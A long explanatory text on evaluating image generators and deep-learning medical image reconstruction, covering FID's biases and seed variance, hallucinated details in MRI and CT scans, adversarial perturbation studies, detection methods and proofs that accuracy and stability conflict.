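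Heusel and colleagues introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to make this comparison. The computer passes a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through Inception, and records 2,048 numbers (features) from near the end of the network for each image. It then summarises each set by its average features $\mu$ and by a table $\Sigma$ of how the features vary together (the covariance matrix). FID is the distance between two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with these values:

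$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_R - \mu_G\|^2 + \text{tr}\left(\Sigma_R + \Sigma_G - 2(\Sigma_R \Sigma_G)^{1/2}\right)$$

The letters $R$ and $G$ stand for real and generated, and "tr" adds up the diagonal of a table. Lower is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

$$\text{FID} = (\mu_R - \mu_G)^2 + (\sigma_R - \sigma_G)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread (standard deviation). Suppose the real images have mean 0 and spread 1, and the generated ones have mean 0.5 and spread 0.8. The FID is $0.5^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29$. The difference in means contributes most of it, and the generator's lack of variety adds the rest.

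Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging images with increasing amounts of noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and by mixing unrelated photographs into a set of faces. In each case, FID rose steadily with the damage. It soon became the standard score for image generators, and according to Dufour and colleagues, a shift of half a point can reorder a leaderboard.

### Biases of FID

FID compares only averages and covariances, so it cannot detect any other difference. Suppose again that there is one feature, and its real values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. A generator that produces only the values −1 and +1, equally often, has the same mean and spread, so its FID is zero even though it has collapsed to two outputs.

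The score also depends on the number of images used to compute it. With one feature and $n$ generated images, chance error in the measured average adds $\sigma_G^2/n$ to the expected value of the first term. In the example with an FID of 0.29, ten generated images would add $0.64/10 = 0.064$. The addition is always positive and is larger for a generator with more varied output. With 50,000 images it is negligible for one feature, but the full measure requires estimating about two million covariances. In 2020, Min Jin Chong and David Forsyth proved that FID has a bias of this kind, which differs from model to model, so sampling error alone can reverse a ranking.

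Dufour and colleagues list further problems that others have found. Resizing or compressing the images differently can shift FID by as much as the gains that papers report. Inception learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and a generator can lower its FID by matching the mix of those classes without making images that look any better to people. Diffusion models also score worse on FID, relative to other generators, than they do with human raters. George Stein and colleagues reported this in 2023 and recommended replacing Inception with DINOv2, a newer network that learned from images without labels. Most researchers still report the original FID, partly so they can compare their results with a decade of earlier papers.

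### Precision and recall

Poor images and too little variety both raise FID, so the score alone cannot show which fault a generator has. Precision and recall measure the two separately. The common version draws a ball around each real image in feature space, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn in the same way around the generated images.

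Suppose each image has one feature and $k = 1$. Six real images have the values 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9, so the ball around each has radius 1. A generator produces 1.5, 2 and 2.5. All three fall inside these balls, so precision is 100%. The balls around the generated values have radius 0.5 and contain only the real values 1, 2 and 3. Recall is 50% because the generator missed the cluster around 8.

Precision takes no account of variety or of the request. A generator that produced the same excellent photograph every time would score 100%.

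Recall can also rise because of a single bad image. Suppose the generator in the example produces one more image, with the unrealistic value 20. Its nearest generated neighbour is 2.5, so its ball has radius 17.5 and contains the real values 3, 7, 8 and 9. Recall jumps from 50% to 100%, while precision falls to 75%. A measure called coverage avoids this by keeping the balls around the real images and counting how many contain a generated one. In the example, it stays at 50%. None of these measures detects copying, so a generator that reproduced the real images in the comparison set would score 100% on all three.

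### Underspecification

A training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on test data like the training data but behave differently in use. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called such procedures underspecified and reported examples from several fields, including medical imaging and language processing. In one, networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease had similar scores on the standard test, but their accuracy varied on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

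In the simplest case, a model with two weights predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and in all the training data the two inputs are equal to each other and to the right answer. Any weights that add up to 1 then fit the data perfectly. Because the inputs are equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its initial value, which depends on the random seed. Weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3, while weights that start at −0.2 and 0.4 end at 0.2 and 0.8. The two trained models make the same predictions whenever the inputs are equal, but for a new case with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, one predicts 0.7 and the other 0.2.

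It helps here to test the model under the conditions in which it will be used, or to train it on data in which the two inputs sometimes differ, but more test data of the same kind would not help.

A generator's test score can change from one training run to the next. Morales, Jurie and Fadili (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning*, trained 30 diffusion models from different starting weights at each of four depths. The data were points in a plane, arranged in eight clusters around a ring. They plotted a curve of precision against recall for each model and measured how far the 30 curves at each depth spread. The spread was smallest for networks with two or four blocks of layers, and larger for those with one or eight. It also grew with less training data. The deeper networks trained for longer, so depth may not be the only cause of the differences, and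 points in a plane are much simpler than photographs.

### The FID Lottery

In June 2026, Dufour and colleagues published the same kind of measurement for a realistic image generator. They used SiT, a family of flow-matching networks that produce ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels from a class label such as "golden retriever". In the main experiment, described earlier, they trained 25 networks with the same recipe for 400,000 steps each. They generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each network, each set with its own sampling seed, and computed the FID of every set, which gave 250 values.

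The best value was 33.59 and the worst was 35.69, a difference due only to chance. The copies' averages had a standard deviation of 0.438, or 1.26% of the overall mean of 34.74, while the ten values from a single copy had a standard deviation of about 0.137. Researchers who report an error bar usually get it by drawing more images from one network, which captures only the smaller variation. Drawing ten times as many samples would reduce the standard deviation within a copy from 0.137 to about 0.04, but the 0.438 between copies would stay the same.

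### Where the variation comes from

To separate the causes, Dufour and colleagues retrained the network while holding all but one source of randomness fixed.

| What differed between the training runs | Standard deviation of FID between networks | Compared with all sources together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sources | 0.438 | 100% |
| Noise added at each training step | 0.336 | 77% |
| Starting weights | 0.294 | 67% |
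| Order of the training examples | 0.221 | 50% |
| Only the rounding in the hardware | 0.047 | 11% |

The percentages aren't shares of a total. If the sources were independent, the squares of their values would add up to the square of 0.438, but the squares of the three main values alone come to 129% of it. Dufour and colleagues conclude that the sources overlap, so varying one source at a time overstates how much variation fixing it would remove.

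The table's ranking of the sources is uncertain because a standard deviation estimated from 25 networks has a standard error of roughly 14%. The lead of training noise over starting weights could easily be chance, and so could the excess over 100%. DINOv2 features and precision and coverage gave the same order, but those scores came from the same networks, so they are not independent evidence. It is safer to conclude only that all three sources matter, which still contradicts the common assumption that different seeds mainly mean different starting weights.

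The last row is the same-seed control. The researchers trained 24 networks with identical seeds, so only the rounding could differ. The final weights typically differed by 5 to 6% of their overall size, which makes these truly different networks, yet their FIDs were almost the same. Even the 0.047 may be mostly sampling noise. Each network's score is an average over ten sets of images that vary by 0.119, and such an average would still vary by about 0.04 if the networks were identical. (Rounding matters much more when language models write text.)

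Reusing a set of starting weights that did well in one run does not reliably produce another good run. Dufour and colleagues combined ten sets of starting weights with 15 choices of data order and noise. The set with the best average came first for only five of the 15 choices, and most sets ranked among the best three for some choices and the worst three for others. The benefit of a given set therefore depends mainly on the rest of the run.

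Larger networks and longer training didn't remove the variation between copies either. For four network sizes, at checkpoints from 200,000 to 2 million steps, the standard deviation of FID across copies stayed between 0.74% and 2.06% of the mean, with a median of 1.30%. FID improved greatly over the same period, and the standard deviation shrank roughly in proportion.

These differences can be mistaken for progress. Among about 25 runs of the largest network, the luckiest needed at most a little over half as many training steps to match what the unluckiest reached after 2 million. A researcher who happened to compare those two could wrongly report a training method that was almost twice as fast, though a typical pair would differ much less.

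### The effect of guidance

People rarely use such a generator without guidance. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the class label and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference between them by a factor called the guidance scale. At a scale of 1, the program uses the labelled prediction unchanged.

Dufour and colleagues searched for the best guidance scale between 1 and 2 for each of the 250 combinations of training and sampling seed, which took about 14 FID calculations per combination. The mean FID fell from 34.7 to 7.42, and the relative variation between copies fell from 1.26% to 0.67%. But eight of the 25 copies moved at least five places in the ranking, so a network that looks best without guidance may not be best with it.

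The scores are steadier partly because the search adjusts each network to do well on FID. When the researchers scored the same guided images with DINOv2 features, the relative variation was 0.94%, compared with 0.86% without guidance. Guidance greatly improved FID and raised precision from 0.485 to 0.843, but it made the images less varied, with recall falling from 0.314 to 0.135. This loss of variety resembles mild mode collapse, except that the user can turn it up or down.

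### How large a difference has to be

Dufour and colleagues advise researchers to train several networks, report an error bar across them, and treat an FID gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive. Elsewhere in the paper they put the threshold at 2%, and at 3 to 4%. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because 1.3% is the standard deviation of a single network's score. Chance affects both scores in a comparison, so the standard deviation of the gap is $1.3\% \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 1.8%. Two networks trained with the same recipe would therefore differ by more than 1.3% almost half the time. Keeping the risk of a false alarm to the usual 5% requires a threshold of about 3.6%, so a 2% gap between two single networks is only weak evidence of an improvement.

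At an FID of 15, a threshold of 3.6% is about half a point, whereas published methods often differ by 0.1. Even the cheapest way to reduce the uncertainty, training more copies, is expensive. The error bar shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so at this FID it takes about 15 copies to bring the 95% margin on one recipe's average below 0.1. The whole study used around 100,000 hours on H100s, a type of AI processor. Many research groups couldn't afford even a small part of that for one comparison.

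The advice also depends on the measure. With DINOv2 features, retraining moved the score 4.8 times as much as resampling did, compared with 3.2 times for the usual FID. For precision and coverage, retraining and resampling had about the same effect. For recall, resampling moved the score more than three times as much as retraining did, because each new set of images also moves the balls that define the measure.

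All of these figures come from one family of networks, one training method and one dataset. Dufour and colleagues present 1.3% as a guide for that combination, not as a constant. They didn't test generators that work from written prompts, train anything larger than the biggest standard SiT network, or train for more than 2 million steps, so the variation in commercial image generators could be larger or smaller.

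## From 2019: details invented in reconstructed medical images

A medical scan has to show one particular patient, unlike a picture from an image generator. A computer works out the image from the scanner's measurements. A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many directions and measures how much comes out, while an MRI scanner measures the wave patterns (spatial frequencies) that add up to the image. Taking fewer measurements reduces the radiation dose in CT and the time a patient spends in an MRI scanner, but the computer has to fill in what is missing.

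### Filling in missing measurements

Let $x$ be the image, written as a list of $N$ pixel values, and let the table $A$ describe how the scanner turns it into $m$ measurements:

$$y = Ax + e, \qquad m < N$$

where $e$ is noise. When there are fewer measurements than pixels, the data generally do not determine a single image, even without noise, as Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2021), in *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction*, explain. Suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, which is 10. The values 5 and 5 fit this measurement, and so do 8 and 2.

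Classical methods choose between such images with a general assumption about what images look like. They look for the image that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|y - Ax\|_2^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

The first term is the mismatch with the measurements, $R(x)$ is a penalty for unlikely images, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. The pixel values $(5, 5)$ have a penalty of 0 and $(8, 2)$ have a penalty of 6, so a classical method would choose $(5, 5)$.

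A neural network learns from past scans what images usually look like. Engineers take complete scans, discard most of the measurements and train the network to recover the full image, often from a rough first reconstruction. Macdonald, März and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors for Image Reconstructions*, noted that networks often beat classical methods on both image quality and speed. Suppose a measurement shows only that two pixels add up to 10. If the left pixel was usually four times as bright as the right one in past scans, the network will output 8 and 2. For most patients this is the better guess. But for a patient whose true values are 5 and 5, the network has invented a difference, and checking against the measurement will not reveal it because 8 and 2 also add up to 10.

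### Three tests of six networks

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019), Antun, Renna and colleagues tested six published networks, four for MRI and two for CT. The paper appeared in *PNAS* in 2020.

Their first test was a search for tiny harmful perturbations, like the searches for adversarial examples in classifiers. A reconstruction has no label to change, so they looked for a perturbation $r$ that moves the output as far as possible while staying small:

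$$\max_r \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|f(y + Ar) - p(x)\|_2^2 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|r\|_2^2$$

Here $f$ is the network, and $p(x)$ is either its original output or the true image. The search starts from random values and repeatedly follows the gradient uphill.

For the second test, they added playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to the images, as stand-ins for a small detail such as a tumour, and checked whether these survived reconstruction. For the third, they changed the number of measurements without retraining the network. A dash in the table means that the paper's main text describes no result for that case.

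| Network | Scan, and measurements in training | Tiny perturbation | Added symbols | More measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUTOMAP | MRI, 60% of a full scan | Severe distortion | Kept | Not possible |
| Deep MRI | MRI, 33% | Severe distortion | Kept | Better image |
| MRI-VN | MRI, 15% | Misleading artefacts | Degraded | No improvement |
| DAGAN | MRI, 20% | – | Badly blurred | Worse image |
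| Med 50 | CT, 50 projections | Clear artefacts, but less unstable | – | Worse image |
| Ell 50 | CT, 50 projections | – | Lost completely | Much worse image |

Deep MRI kept every symbol, even with only 25% of the measurements, but tiny perturbations could ruin its output. None of the three networks, Deep MRI, AUTOMAP and Ell 50, had trained on such symbols, though Ell 50's failure to reproduce them is perhaps less surprising because it had trained only on pictures of ellipses.

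Smaller failures may be more dangerous. Antun and colleagues stopped their search for perturbations against Deep MRI early to get three of increasing size. The largest produced an image that a doctor would reject at once, but the smallest, which was invisible in the input, produced a wrong image that was hard to dismiss as an error. With AUTOMAP, a heart symbol in a brain scan faded away as the perturbation grew, while the rest of the picture became noisy. Noise is common in MRI, so someone reading the scan might have no reason to suspect anything was missing.

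As a control, Antun and colleagues reconstructed the same altered measurements with classical methods, which the perturbations did not noticeably affect. So the perturbations had not simply made the task impossible. This makes the instability more puzzling than it is in classifiers. A classifier's answer has to jump somewhere, because its labels are separate, but for these scans stable methods already existed. (Later proofs connect the instability to the measurements that the scanner does not take.)

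### Why more data can make the image worse

Extra measurements normally improve an image reconstructed by a classical method, but they made the images from Ell 50, Med 50 and DAGAN worse. This is probably because a network learns to repair the particular damage in its training images, and makes the same repair even when the damage is different.

Suppose that with 50 projections, the rough reconstruction shows every fine detail at 80% of its true contrast. The network learns to multiply the contrast by 1.25, which restores the true value. With more projections, the rough reconstruction might show 95% of the true contrast. The network still multiplies by 1.25 and outputs 119%, increasing the error from 5% to 19%.

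This matters in practice because some MRI machines let the operator change the number of measurements for each scan. Antun and colleagues estimated that a hospital might need hundreds of networks to cover every combination of settings.

### Checking the output against the measurements

One reply was ACID, a method that builds a correction step around the network (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2020, *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction*). The network makes a first image, and a classical step removes detail that looks unlikely. The computer then simulates the measurements this image would have produced and subtracts them from the real ones. The network turns the difference into a correction, which the computer adds to the image, and the cycle repeats.

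Their argument that this converges assumes that the network's error is always smaller than the image it is trying to recover. If the error is at most half as large as the image, each cycle at least halves the part of the error that affects the measurements, and at most about 3% of that part remains after five cycles. But the correction cannot remove an error that leaves the measurements unchanged. In the two-pixel example, the simulated measurement for 8 and 2 is 10, the same as the real one, so the difference is zero and the invented detail stays. For errors of this kind, ACID depends on the classical step and on the network having learned correctly.

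Wu and colleagues tested ACID on Ell 50 and DAGAN, the two networks that had done worst with added symbols. They used 50 projections for CT and 10% of the measurements for MRI. The text was legible again in the ACID images, which scored higher on standard quality measures than either the network or the classical method alone. They also varied the number of CT projections from 10 to 300 and the share of MRI measurements from 1% to 50%. Ell 50 on its own again got worse when given more projections than it was trained on. Wu and colleagues report that ACID removed all three kinds of instability and withstood attacks aimed at the whole procedure.

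### Training with noise

Another reply was that the networks had trained on data that were too clean. In 2020, Martin Genzel, Jan Macdonald and Maximilian März reported that ordinary networks can withstand adversarial perturbations if they are trained with noise. They used total variation as the stable benchmark.

A simple case shows why noise can help. Suppose the computer estimates a value $x$ by multiplying the measurements $y$ by weights $w$ and adding up the results. If each measurement has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is

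$$\mathbb{E}\left[(w \cdot (y + e) - x)^2\right] = (w \cdot y - x)^2 + \sigma^2 \|w\|_2^2$$

The last term penalises large weights, which make an estimate sensitive to measurement errors. Suppose the measurements are $y_1 = x$ and $y_2 = 1.01x$. Both $100(y_2 - y_1)$ and $y_1$ alone give exactly $x$, so clean training data provides no basis for choosing between them. But an error of 0.01 in $y_2$ shifts the first estimate by 1. If noise of size 0.1 is added in training, the expected squared error is 200 for the first formula and 0.01 for the second, so training will strongly favour the second.

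Training on noisy measurements does not guarantee that a reconstruction network will be stable. AUTOMAP's training measurements contained random noise, yet tiny perturbations still severely distorted its images. Noise had also done little to protect the digit classifiers described earlier. The amount of noise and the design of the network probably both matter.

### Classical methods can fail too

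Antun and colleagues had designed each perturbation to harm a network and then tested it on a classical method. This is a sound way to check that the task is still solvable, but it does not show how the classical method performs under a perturbation designed against it.

In 2021, Mohammad Zalbagi Darestani, Akshay Chaudhari and Reinhard Heckel ran this missing comparison on MRI scans. Both the networks and the classical methods were vulnerable to perturbations tailored to them. According to the review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, the networks were more robust than the classical methods. This does not necessarily contradict the mathematical guarantees for classical methods, which limit how much the image can change under certain conditions but may still allow changes large enough for a doctor to notice.

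In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) think the literature as a whole favours classical methods on stability, but they acknowledge that there is no consensus. They say their own results conflict with the resilience that Genzel and colleagues found.

### An extra groove in the brain

Invented details also appear when nobody is trying to cause them. fastMRI is a public collection of raw MRI data, and its organisers have held competitions to reconstruct scans from a fraction of the measurements. In the 2020 competition, radiologists found false brain structures in some of the deep learning entries. One published example shows a sulcus, a groove in the surface of the brain, that the patient did not have. In a knee scan from another 2020 study, which Buğday and colleagues reproduce, a network did the opposite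 and removed the signs of a torn meniscus.

*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), a review by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines a hallucination as a plausible error that may be impactful or benign, depending on the medical task. Streaks across an image are also errors, but a radiologist recognises them and knows their cause. In the review's main example, a network enlarged a coarse CT image and drew two loops of bowel where the patient had one. The mistake becomes clear only in comparison with an image made from complete measurements.

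Under this definition, a method that makes fewer serious errors can still do more harm. Suppose a classical method makes 10 serious errors in 1,000 scans and radiologists catch 9 of them, while a network makes 4 and they catch 1. Radiologists then miss one error from the classical method and three from the network. The definition also makes the count depend on who reads the scans, since an error that convinces a student may be obvious to a specialist.

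### Scanning for false detail

The usual quality scores compare whole images, so a small invented structure barely affects them. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, proposed a test that compares small patches with the same patches in a reference image made from complete measurements. The computer splits each patch into spatial frequencies, from broad shapes to fine detail, and groups them into rings of similar frequency. For each ring $q_i$, it calculates how well the two patches agree:

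$$\text{FRC}(q_i) = \frac{\sum_{q \in q_i} \hat{f}_1(q)\, \hat{f}_2^*(q)}{\sqrt{\sum_{q \in q_i} |\hat{f}_1(q)|^2 \; \sum_{q \in q_i} |\hat{f}_2(q)|^2}}$$

where $\hat{f}_1$ and $\hat{f}_2$ are the frequency components of the two patches, and the star marks the complex conjugate. If a ring had just two components, with values 3 and 4 in one patch and 4 and 3 in the other, the agreement would be $24/25 = 0.96$.

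Agreement normally falls towards the finest details, where noise dominates. The test finds the frequency at which agreement drops below a set level, 0.5 for the CT images, and flags the patch if that frequency is too low. To decide how low is too low, the researchers marked hallucinations in five images, with advice from a medical officer. The test missed small errors when patches were large and raised false alarms when they were very small, so the researchers settled on 64 by 64 pixels for CT.

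They then applied the test to 188 CT images from one patient, divided into 12,032 patches. They reduced the resolution of the images by a factor of four and compared how well two GANs and bicubic interpolation, a simple formula that blends neighbouring pixels, restored them. Each image had a smooth version, like the images used to train the first GAN, and a sharp version.

| Method | Patches flagged, smooth images | Patches flagged, sharp images |
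| --- | --- | --- |
| Bicubic interpolation | 36.8% | 39.0% |
| First GAN (SRGAN) | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Second GAN (SR-WGAN) | 4.2% | 7.5% |

The second GAN scored better than the first on the standard measures of image quality, but the test flagged slightly more of its patches. Kc and colleagues say false alarms may account for some of the difference. The first GAN's rate of flagged patches rose by about three-quarters on sharp images, so a change in how the hospital processes its scans could affect the rate.

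The researchers call these percentages hallucination rates, but the top row shows that they don't count only hallucinations. Interpolation can only blur an image, yet its rate is ten times that of a GAN. The test detects any loss of agreement with the reference, whatever its cause, so a person still has to look at the flagged patches. When the researchers and a medical officer did this for four MRI scans, most of the patches contained an anomaly.

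The MRI results also bear on the argument about classical methods. With a third of the measurements, the test flagged 43 of 196 patches from a network called U-Net and 42 from a total-variation method, both fewer than the 60 from a plain reconstruction. But the sample was small, at four scans, and the U-Net had been trained on scans of adults, while the test scans were of children.

### Measuring errors beyond the expected range

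Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, took a statistical approach. They break each image into small patterns of different sizes, positions and directions (wavelets or shearlets), each with a number for its strength. Using images with known answers, they work out how far the network's value for each pattern usually is from the truth, and set a range wide enough to contain the truth 99% of the time. The score counts only the part of an error that lies beyond this range:

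$$H_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left\{\max\left(|\hat{\Phi}_j - \hat{Y}_j| - \hat{R}_j,\; 0\right),\; \theta\right\}\right]$$

For pattern $j$, $\hat{\Phi}_j$ is the network's value, $\hat{Y}_j$ is the true value and $\hat{R}_j$ is the allowed error. $\theta$ keeps a single huge error from dominating. If the network's value is 0.9, the true value is 0.3 and the allowed error is 0.2, the excess is 0.4.

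The 99% guarantee holds only if new images come from the same source as the calibration images, and an unusual patient's images may not. The allowed error also depends on the network's past errors. If a network is often badly wrong about a pattern, its allowed error might be 0.7, and the same mistake would then score zero. So it makes sense to read CHEM alongside the ordinary error, as Li and colleagues do.

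The tests of CHEM used galaxy images and ordinary photographs, not medical scans. In the galaxy images, a U-Net with 7.8 million weights, trained to minimise squared error, produced false textures. A network with 99 million weights and another with about 22,000 produced no noticeable hallucinations, so size alone does not explain the problem.

Both sFRC and CHEM need a true image for comparison, so they can test a product before a hospital buys it but cannot check a new patient's scan. Macdonald and colleagues favour an interval network, which instead gives a range for every pixel, with a wide range serving as a warning. In their CT tests, they attacked a network or added the outline of a dove to the image. Changes in the warning map correlated with the affected areas at 0.56 for the attack and 0.52 for the dove. This is useful but far from reliable, and the calculation compares the map with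 and without the disturbance, while a hospital would have only one of the two.

### Inserting a chosen detail

In February 2026, Buğday and colleagues showed that an attacker can choose what a network invents. They took an MRI network's normal output, drew a short white line in the middle, and searched for a perturbation $\delta$ of the raw measurements $z$ that would make the network draw the line itself:

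$$\min_\delta \; \frac{\|m \odot (F(z + \delta) - y_t)\|_2^2}{\|m\|_1} + \frac{\|(1 - m) \odot (F(z + \delta) - F(z))\|_2^2}{\|1 - m\|_1}$$

Here $F$ is the network, $y_t$ is the image with the line, and the mask $m$ is 1 where the line goes and 0 elsewhere. The first term rewards drawing the line, and the second rewards keeping the rest of the image unchanged. No measurement could change by more than one millionth in the data's units.

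They attacked two networks trained on fastMRI data, U-Net and the more advanced VarNet, and measured how much the inputs and outputs changed relative to their overall size. To compare the inputs, they converted the raw measurements to images without a network.

| Network and scan | Average change in input | Average change in output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U-Net, knee (one receiver coil) | 1% | 17% |
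| U-Net, knee (several coils) | 2% | 23% |
| U-Net, brain (several coils) | 1% | 76% |
| VarNet, knee (several coils) | 2% | 42% |
| VarNet, brain (several coils) | 1% | 10% |

Neither network was consistently safer. U-Net's results on brain scans varied so widely that a minority of very large failures probably raised the average. The damage often spread beyond the line, changing the shape of a knee joint or adding what looked like grooves in a brain. Buğday and colleagues judged that these changes could mislead an expert, but they do not report testing this with radiologists.

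They also tried to detect the attacks by comparing each network image with a total-variation image from the same measurements. Three standard scores were almost the same for clean and attacked scans, so none of them could reliably reveal an attack.

### From the worst case to the clinic

A worst-case search shows how badly a network can fail, but not how often it will. Buğday and colleagues write that ordinary noise could cause similar distortions. Their experiment does not test this, because they used 150 gradient steps to find each perturbation. In classifiers, random noise almost never points in the most harmful directions, and the same may be true in image reconstruction. A deliberate attacker would need access to a scanner's raw data, and probably to the network as well.

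Reconstruction can also go wrong in ordinary use, for example when a patient moves or has anatomy that was rare in the training data, or when a hospital chooses a faster scan. The review *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* warns that hallucinations become more likely as the number of measurements falls. Excessive smoothing can also imitate a sign of cancer in one part of the prostate, and a real but subtle finding near the edge of the gland may disappear. The review recommends similar caution with networks and with conventional ways of speeding up a scan.

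The false structures in the fastMRI competition and the flagged patches in the tests by Kc and colleagues are better evidence about ordinary use, since nobody attacked those networks. But they do not give a rate of harmful errors per patient. The CT tests with GANs used one patient, and the MRI tests used four scans. To show with 95% confidence that such errors affect fewer than one scan in 1,000, researchers would have to check about 3,000 independent scans against complete references and find no errors of this kind. Antun and colleagues argued that each network would need its own count, repeated for every pattern of measurements it is meant to handle. FDA authorisations of AI software for reconstructing and processing medical images have grown by about 25% a year since 2018, according to Kc and colleagues.

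## From 2020: proofs that accuracy and stability can conflict

Tiny perturbations had ruined the output of several MRI networks. In 2020, Gottschling and colleagues proved that this instability comes partly from the reconstruction task itself, not just from poor design or training. Any reconstruction method that is accurate on certain pairs of images must be unstable near them. Other mathematicians then studied the related problem that a stable and accurate network may exist even though training never produces it.

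### Two images with nearly the same measurements

Some changes to an image leave the measurements exactly the same, such as the change from $(5, 5)$ to $(8, 2)$ in the earlier two-pixel example. These changes form the kernel, or null space, of the measurement table $A$. The kernel is usually large. A 256-by-256-pixel MRI image has 65,536 values, so a scan that takes a quarter as many measurements has a kernel of 49,152 dimensions.

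Suppose two images $x$ and $x'$ look different but give nearly the same measurements, and a network $\Psi$ reconstructs both with an error of at most $\eta$. The direct distance between the images can't be longer than a route that passes through the two reconstructions:

$$\|x - x'\| \le \|x - \Psi(Ax)\| + \|\Psi(Ax) - \Psi(Ax')\| + \|\Psi(Ax') - x'\|$$

The first and last terms on the right are at most $\eta$ each, so the two reconstructions must be at least $\|x - x'\| - 2\eta$ apart. Dividing by the gap between the measurements gives a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant:

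$$L \ge \frac{\|x - x'\| - 2\eta}{\|Ax - Ax'\|}$$

If the images are a distance of 1 apart and their measurements differ by 0.01, a network with an error of 0.1 on each image has a constant of at least $0.8/0.01 = 80$. Reducing the error to 0.01 raises the bound to 98, so a more accurate network has to be more sensitive. Conversely, if the constant is at most 10, the network must have an error of at least 0.45 on one of the two images.

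The published theorem uses a single number for both the error and the measurement gap. In this example, that number would have to be 0.1, which would lower the guaranteed constant to 8. But the theorem also covers all measurements in a small ball around $Ax$ and holds for any mathematical distance between images, including one designed to match human vision.

Gottschling and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a tumour of size 0.4 that changed the measurements by only about 0.0056, because the scan sampled mainly low frequencies and the tumour had almost no low-frequency content. If the network's errors were no larger than that change, its local Lipschitz constant would be at least 70. One small perturbation made the network add the tumour to the healthy image, and another made it remove the tumour from the image that contained it. A classical method did not show the real tumour at all.

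Requiring the output to agree with the measurements does not prevent the instability, because a network that reconstructs both images perfectly already meets this requirement and is still unstable.

### The same trade-off in a classical method

The argument does not require $\Psi$ to be a neural network. The trade-off is easier to see in a classical method because the user can set it directly. Suppose a scanner registers one component $f$ of an image weakly, so that the measurement is $y = 0.1f$. The method chooses the $f$ that minimises $\frac{1}{2}(y - 0.1f)^2 + \lambda f^2$, where a larger $\lambda$ favours smaller values of $f$. For this kind of penalty, *Stability of Image-Reconstruction Algorithms* (del Aguila Pla, Neumayer and Unser, 2022) gives the Lipschitz bound $\sqrt{\sigma}/(\sigma + 2\lambda)$, where $\sigma = 0.1^2 = 0.01$ here.

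| $\lambda$ | Share of the true value recovered | Magnification of measurement errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.001 | 83% | 8.3 |
| 0.01 | 33% | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.5 |

Each gain in stability removes the same proportion of the signal. Many modern classical methods instead penalise the sum of absolute values, which favours images with few non-zero components. According to del Aguila Pla and colleagues, the standard stability guarantee for those methods requires rather strict conditions on $A$.

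### How likely the worst case is

The lower bound, like a worst-case search, does not measure how often a patient's scan will go wrong. Gottschling and colleagues argue that instabilities are "not rare events", but they prove only that random noise causes them with a probability above zero, which could be one in a billion. They later proved that the probability can be arbitrarily close to 1 for some noise with a small non-zero average. But such noise can be aimed in a harmful direction, whereas ordinary scanner noise would point that way only by accident.

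Their experiments with ordinary noise are suggestive but small. They drew 100 random noise patterns for the Deep MRI network and chose, by eye, the one that caused the worst artefact, a false dark area. They also show false dark areas from the worst of 20 new patterns and from a single new pattern. They tested only one network, and choosing by eye makes it impossible to estimate how often such artefacts occur.

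It is also unclear how often networks in use meet the theorem's conditions, which require a network to accurately reconstruct two images that look different but have almost the same measurements. Gottschling and colleagues expect training sets to contain many such pairs because the kernel is so large. But most of its 49,152 dimensions contain patterns that look like static, and two patients' scans will usually also differ in the measured frequencies. Finding out would require searching a training set for such pairs.

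Whether a constant of 80 is a fault depends on the scanner's noise. If the noise is far below 0.01, a gap of 0.01 between the measurements reflects a real difference between the images, and a good method should respond to it. If the noise is well above 0.01, no method can reliably use the measurements to tell the two images apart, even if a network appears to.

### A stable network can also invent details

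The later version of the kernel paper separates hallucination from instability. Suppose a detail $d$, such as a small lesion, changes the measurements by at most $\delta$, and a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ reconstructs the image $x + d$ with an error of at most $\delta$. Now the network receives a scan of $x$ without the detail, with noise of at most $\delta$. These measurements differ from those of $x + d$ by at most $2\delta$, so the output moves by at most $2L\delta$. The reconstruction is therefore

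$$\Psi(Ax + e) = x + d + z, \qquad \|z\| \le (1 + 2L)\delta$$

If $\delta = 0.01$ and the network is very stable, with $L = 2$, its output is within 0.05 of the image with the detail. If the detail has size 1, the network reproduces it almost perfectly in the image of a patient who does not have it.

Gottschling and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct a brain image with two artificial details, a thumb that was visible in the measurements and a Mickey Mouse shape that was invisible in them. When they gave the network scans without the Mickey Mouse shape, it added the shape anyway. It didn't add the thumb to the scan that lacked it, because the measurements showed its absence.

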